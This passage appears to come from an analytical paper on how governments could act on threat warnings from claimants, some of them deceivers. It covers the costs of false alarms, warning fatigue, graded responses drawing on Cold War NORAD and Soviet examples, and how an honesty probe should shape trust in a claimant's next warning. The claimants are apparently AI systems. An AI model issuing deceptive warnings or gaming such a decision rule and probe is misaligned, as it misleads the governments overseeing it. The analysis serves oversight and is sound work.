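Under the decision rule, false alarms are often worth tolerating. With a threshold of 1.25%, the governments would accept up to 79 unnecessary measures for each one that addressed a real threat. In the numerical example, acting on all 1,585 bare warnings would lead to about 16 unnecessary measures for each necessary one. It would cause 15,850 units of loss and prevent 76,000.

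This assumes that people respond to the last warning as well as to the first. If operators grew tired of warnings and carried out the measure so badly that it averted less than about 170 units, it would no longer be worth taking. A single claimant would seldom cause such fatigue, since it would warn about once every 53 years. A hundred claimants watching for different threats would together issue nearly two warnings a year, including about one true warning every nine years.

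Military experience shows that getting used to false alarms can be both useful and dangerous. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the error and did not obey. He thinks the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems generally made operators more sceptical, and so less likely to act on a false alarm. But the same scepticism could make them dismiss a real one. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said he was disturbed by "complacency" about false alerts.

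Graded responses reduce the harm from false alarms. NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to the next level, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to a conference with the president. The governments could similarly respond to a warning alone with an inspection and the temporary measure, but require much stronger evidence before doing anything they could not reverse.

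A false warning should also affect how the governments treat the claimant's next one. In the numerical example, deceivers issue about a third of all false warnings. If the governments knew that a claimant's warning had been false but not why, its next warning would have only about a 0.5% chance of being true. That is below the threshold even for the temporary measure, so they might ignore a sincere claimant because of one honest mistake. If the probe had read "honest" during the false alarm, the chance would be about 3.7%, enough to justify the measure. The governments therefore have reason to find out why a false alarm happened, even after the danger has passed.
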